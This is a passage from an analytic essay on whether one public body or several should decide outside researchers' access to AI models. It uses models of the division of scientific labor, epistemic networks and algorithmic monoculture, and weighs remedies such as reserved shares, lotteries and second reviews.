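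The refusal formula also assumes that each body has a pass mark and room for everyone who meets it. Free credits work roughly like that, but places inside a company are limited, like jobs. With a fixed number of places, several deciders leave out as many applicants as one does, as *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* points out. In its example, two firms each hire one of three candidates, and every ranking is equally likely. A given candidate misses out in 2 of 6 cases if the firms share a ranking and in 12 of 36 if each has its own, which is a third either way. Splitting an access body in three would therefore change which questions miss out on scarce places, but would reduce their number only if it created more places.

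For research on one company's training or customers, that company alone already decides who gets access. If an outside body decided instead, researchers would still have one place to apply.

Requiring an outside body's approval on top of the company's would make refusal more likely. If each refuses a proposal 60% of the time, independently of the other, the chance of refusal is 1 − 0.4², or 84%. If they follow one opinion half of the time and decide independently otherwise, it is 72%. A plan for a single access body would have to specify whether companies keep their own veto, because that could matter more for neglected questions than the number of bodies.

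### When a planner should divide the work

Philosophers of science have asked how a community should spread its effort over rival approaches. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) assigns this decision to an imaginary "philosopher-monarch" who commands every scientist and can judge the merits of every theory without error.

Suppose that N chemists want to know the structure of a molecule, and that they can use either of two methods. If n of them use a method, it succeeds with probability

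p(1 − e⁻ᵃⁿ)

where p is the most the method can achieve with unlimited effort and a is how quickly it responds to extra people. If p₁ is the larger of the two maximum probabilities, the best number to assign to the better method is

n = (aN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2a

With 100 chemists, a = 0.05, p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.3, the group succeeds 60% of the time if everyone uses the better method. The best split is 57 on the better method and 43 on the worse one, which raises the success rate to 83%. Splitting helps because extra people on the better method soon add very little, so the first few people add more on the worse one.

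By the same formula, small groups should concentrate on one method. With the same numbers, everyone in a group of 14 or fewer should use the better method. A company that can take only a few outside teams may therefore have good reason to give them all the most promising question, if teams respond to scale as these chemists do.

The result survives large errors in the monarch's judgement, so it can still inform real organisations, whose judgement is imperfect. Suppose the monarch thinks the weaker method has a maximum probability of success of 3% when it is really 30%. The formula would still put 20 chemists on it, and the community would succeed 78% of the time, only five percentage points below what a correct estimate would achieve. Assigning no chemists to the method would lower the success rate by 23 points.

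Kitcher also shows that a community can divide its work without a planner. If each chemist wants a prize, and everyone on the successful method has an equal chance of winning it, some will move to the less crowded method because fewer people would compete with them for the prize. With the numbers above, 72 chemists settle on the better method and 28 on the other, and the community succeeds 81% of the time, almost as often as it would under the monarch.

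If a method needs many people before it produces results, a single chemist who leaves the popular method for it achieves nothing. So nobody leaves, even though everyone would be better off if ten people moved at the same time. Kitcher's remedy is the laboratory director, whose staff move together when the director does. An access body could do something similar by approving several linked projects on a neglected question at once.

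The model assumes a fixed number of researchers, methods that cannot both succeed, and answers that everyone recognises as right or wrong. The last assumption fits safety research badly, because when a test finds no sign of deception, the AI model may be honest or the test may be poor. Prizes also do little for a neglected question in AI safety if researchers can't get the access they need to study it.

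*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) reaches a compatible result with a different model, in which a mix of mavericks and followers is ideal in many areas of research. The mavericks' discoveries make the followers more productive, so a reviewer who judged mavericks only by their own results would undervalue them.

### Agreeing too soon

A community can also settle on the wrong answer because it stops collecting evidence about the alternative. The philosopher Zollman (2009) gives the example of peptic ulcers. An influential study in 1954 persuaded most researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach, so they concentrated on acid. The study was flawed, but the bacterial explanation did not recover until the 1980s.

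In his simplest model, doctors choose between an old drug that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time. They don't know whether the new drug is slightly better or slightly worse. Each prescribes whichever seems better, then learns from their own results and those of the colleagues they talk to. If an unlucky run of results leads everyone to go back to the old drug, nobody collects more evidence on the new one and the mistake becomes permanent. Groups in which everyone talks to everyone agree faster but are wrong more often than groups in which each doctor talks to only two others.

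*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations with larger gaps between the drugs, larger groups and more patients. Sparse communication helped only when there were few researchers, little data and almost no difference between the drugs. Otherwise it just slowed the researchers down, so the simulations don't support a general recommendation that scientists communicate less. The original gap between the drugs was 0.1 percentage points, and a doctor would need about a million patients for a difference that small to reach two standard errors.

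The finding about communication is fragile, but the reason the mistake lasts applies directly to access. A body that refuses every study of some type of failure gets no results that could show it was wrong, whereas if it approves a bad project, it finds out when the project fails. Over time it would have plenty of evidence that it approves too much and almost none that it refuses too much, and its staff could become more confident in their refusals without ever testing them.

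### Shared rankings and uniform advice

Kleinberg and Raghavan explain why a second opinion can be valuable even if it is no better than the first. In their model, two firms each hire one person, using either a shared ranking of candidates or separate rankings.

For example, suppose a reviewer ranks three proposals for two access places, and each pair in the wrong order halves a ranking's probability. The correct ranking then has a probability of 8/21 and the completely reversed one 1/21. If one reviewer's top two proposals get the places, the best proposal misses out 14% of the time. If a second reviewer, equally accurate and independent, fills the second place from the remaining two proposals, the best one misses out 12% of the time. A slightly more accurate single reviewer, who puts the best proposal first 59% of the time instead of 57%, still does worse than the two reviewers, leaving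 it out 13% of the time.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a shared ranking can do harm in this way under two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, a ranking's first choice must on average be better than its second. The firm that chooses second must also do better when the firm that chose first was less accurate. Kleinberg and Raghavan also assume that firms agree about what makes a candidate valuable, and that one candidate's value doesn't depend on who else gets hired. The second assumption is doubtful for research, because two studies of the same question usually overlap. Including the overlap would strengthen the case for variety.

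The harm may be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) measures the loss in this setting and concludes that monoculture is "not that bad". The two percentage points in the example above also hardly justify, by themselves, a second organisation.

In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated the effect of uniform advice on 100 research teams. Each team made 20 yes-or-no choices about its methods, and the value of one choice could depend on others. An AI tool advised every team to copy ten choices from whichever team was currently doing best. Averaged over the simulation, the teams' methods were 25% less varied than in the same community without the tool.

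Even with less variety, the teams ended up with better solutions if the ten choices could be made largely separately from the other ten, if the teams didn't ask for advice too often, and if they had limited expertise of their own. Outside those conditions, the advice sped up early progress but then brought little or no benefit, or led to a worse result. Some communities settled early on a mediocre solution, while others lost time on advice that didn't suit their other choices.

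Fazelpour and colleagues then tried to fix the tool. Choosing at random among the best 10% of teams, instead of always copying the leader, helped only on problems that could be split neatly into parts. Advice tailored to each team's situation helped on a much wider range of problems, but the simulated tool could perfectly predict the effect of each suggestion, which no reviewer can do.

The teams could reject any advice that did not improve their results, though they lost a turn, whereas a researcher cannot reject a refusal. The advice in the simulation is therefore more like the guidance around an access programme than the programme's decisions. If a body published a sample proposal, or if applicants studied last year's successful ones, many would probably copy the approved methods even where their own would have been better. That could produce a research monoculture while the list of approved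 topics still looked varied.

### The case for one body

Security is the best argument for a single body. As the figures above show, a researcher with a dangerous project couldn't try one reviewer after another until somebody made a mistake. A single body could also apply the same rules to everyone about who may see a model without its safeguards, where researchers must work and what they may take away. With several bodies, the system would be only as safe as the weakest set of rules, since anyone with bad intentions would look for it.

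A single body could also be more independent of the laboratories. Evaluators now depend on invitations, and the investigators of the Hugging Face attack admitted that this had influenced their report. A public body with legal power to require access would remove that pressure. It could send someone to study discrimination or the effects of chatbots on users, and the company could not refuse because the question was embarrassing or commercially useless.

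A single body could deliberately support neglected questions. A company sees only the applications it receives, while a single body would see everyone's. It could notice, for example, that forty teams wanted to study interpretability and none had proposed studying how to control an untrustworthy model. This is the monarch's one real advantage over ambitious chemists, who move to a neglected method only if it is already good enough for each of them to switch alone.

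A single body's mistakes would also be easier to find. If several bodies each apply their own rules, a topic can disappear because of the order in which they chose or which places were left, and nobody is clearly responsible. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* makes this point about hiring, where one shared ranking makes it easier to detect and correct discrimination.

The same paper argues that a single decision-maker can get the benefits of many by combining their judgements. A system that combines several algorithms can do at least as well as the same algorithms used separately, and often better. An access body could appoint reviewers who disagree, and give some places to proposals that only one of them liked. The paper suggests that such combinations may not be practical in hiring, and they might be even harder in a public agency, where a committee usually has to agree on a reason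 for each decision.

### Replies

None of these arguments requires the same people to judge both how dangerous a proposal is and how interesting it is. One office could check every proposal for security, and several bodies could then decide which of the safe ones to support. This would keep most of the security benefit and a good deal of the variety. On the figures above, a dangerous project would have at most a 5% chance of getting through, however many bodies there were. If the security office also wrongly refused 10% of harmless proposals, the neglected question would fail 47% of the time with three half-independent bodies behind the office, against 64% with only one.

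Security decisions would be hardest to keep separate from judgements about research on the questions that worry people most. A study of how well a model without safeguards could help to plan a biological attack is dangerous because of its subject, so a security officer would have to decide whether the knowledge was worth the risk. If security refusals fell mostly on a few topics, the office would narrow the field without intending to.

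A body independent of companies would still depend on whoever appoints its staff and funds it. If that is a government, researchers may find it difficult to get approval for a study that would embarrass the government or delay a model it wants. Reports that the White House asked companies to withhold models from British testers suggest that access can become a matter of foreign policy. When several companies make separate decisions about access, a researcher whom one dislikes can still study another's models, whereas a single national body could shut a researcher it dislikes out of all of them.

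If the body drew its reviewers from the laboratories and elite universities that Klinger and colleagues tentatively ranked as narrow, it could have new rules but still favor the same kinds of research as those institutions. This corresponds to a high c in the model, and creating two more bodies staffed in the same way would hardly reduce it.

A single access body could support neglected research questions, but its officials would have stronger reasons to refuse them. They would be blamed if a project they approved leaked something dangerous. If they refused a project that would have found a serious flaw, the loss would probably go unnoticed. Companies have the same incentive, but the pressure on a public body could be greater because it would take the blame for every laboratory's accidents.

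The Canadian institute's support for neural networks is an argument for having at least one decision-maker with unusual tastes, but it does not show that an official with sole control would have them. The evidence on star scientists is more relevant to a single access body. Outsiders seem to have avoided the stars' subfields, and researchers might likewise avoid questions they thought the body disliked, even if it had never refused one.

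### Remedies within one body

If a government created a single access body anyway, its rules could preserve some variety through a *reserved share*, a number of places set aside for questions that would otherwise be rejected. In the earlier example, a company received 100 applications on four topics, split 40, 30, 20 and 10, and accepted 14, 4, 2 and 0, which gave a concentration index of 0.54. If the body first gave every topic two places and then filled the remaining twelve by rank, as 8, 3, 1 and 0, the totals would be 10, 5, 3 and 2. The index would fall to 0.345, close to the 0.33 expected from random selection.

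Reserved shares help most when a reviewer dismisses a topic, which is the damaging mistake in Kitcher's model. But some of the reserved places will go to weaker proposals, and two places may be too few if a topic needs a critical mass. Applicants will also describe familiar projects in the vocabulary of neglected topics, and the body will have to decide, for example, whether an interpretability tool for detecting deception counts as interpretability or deception. The body would probably do better to reserve places for a few broad groups of questions, change the groups every few years and ask outsiders to propose them.

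With a lottery, the body wouldn't have to judge which topics are neglected. It would reject proposals that were unsafe or clearly poor, perhaps accept a few outstanding ones, and draw lots among the rest. Suppose 60 of the 100 applications qualify, with topics in the same proportions as before, and the body draws 20. The smallest topic, with six qualified proposals, would get two places on average. It would get none in about 8% of draws, whereas it got none in the company's selection.

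Some research funders already use lotteries. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used one to award its Explorer Grants since 2013, and most applicants who answered a survey accepted the method. This is evidence that applicants tolerate lotteries, but not that lotteries broaden the research a funder supports. An access body that used one should compare the topics of the qualified applications with those a panel would have chosen.

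A lottery can't correct the decision about who qualifies. If reviewers think a type of question is not about safety, proposals to study it never enter the draw. Similarly, in the simulation by Fazelpour and colleagues, choosing at random among the top teams did not help teams whose circumstances the advice ignored. The qualifying rules should therefore be short, and should cover competence and security more than the importance of the research.

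Unlike the other remedies, lotteries would also make it possible to measure what access does to researchers' topics and results, by following both the qualified applicants who win a place and those who lose, since the two groups differ only by chance. Almost every study of narrowing has had to compare groups that differed in other ways, such as companies and universities, or scientists who use AI and scientists who don't. With enough applicants, an access lottery would give a clean comparison after a few rounds.

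Having a second reviewer reconsider refusals restores some of the independence that several bodies would provide. With q at 0.6, the chance that a neglected question is refused falls to 36% if the second reviewer is fully independent, and to 48% if the two reviewers share one opinion half of the time. Applying the same rule to security refusals would nearly double the chance of approving a dangerous project, from 5% to almost 10%. Second reviews should therefore cover refusals for lack of interest, poor fit or low priority, while security refusals should go to a separate, stricter appeal.

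The second reviewer shouldn't see the first one's reasons before forming a view. The Event Horizon Telescope project, which produced the first picture of a black hole, kept four opinions independent within one organisation. Four teams worked on the image separately, with different methods, and compared results only at the end. An access body could do this with few extra resources, and could choose the second reviewer from a different discipline, country or kind of employer. It might also rotate its reviewers, so that no one person's tastes governed a topic for a decade.

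The body would publish the number of applications, approvals and refusals for each topic, along with the main ground for refusal, so that outsiders could check whether any of this was working. A single year's counts would prove little, because if 10 of 100 applications concerned a topic and the body filled 20 places at random, the topic would get no places about 10% of the time. The chance of that happening three rounds in a row is less than one in a thousand, so luck would no longer be a plausible explanation, though weak proposals might still be the reason.

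Published counts need broad categories, because a detailed list of refused projects could point attackers towards weaknesses that nobody has fixed. But broad categories can hide gaps. A body that supported plenty of work on "misuse" might never have approved a study of fraud. An independent auditor with access to the full applications could re-sort them into finer categories and publish only the resulting index.

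Published counts also can't include people who never applied. To find them, the body could ask researchers each year, before it announces what it intends to support, which questions they would study if they were sure of access. If many would like to study a topic but hardly anyone applies, the body's rules or reputation is probably putting people off, even if its record of refusals looks fair.
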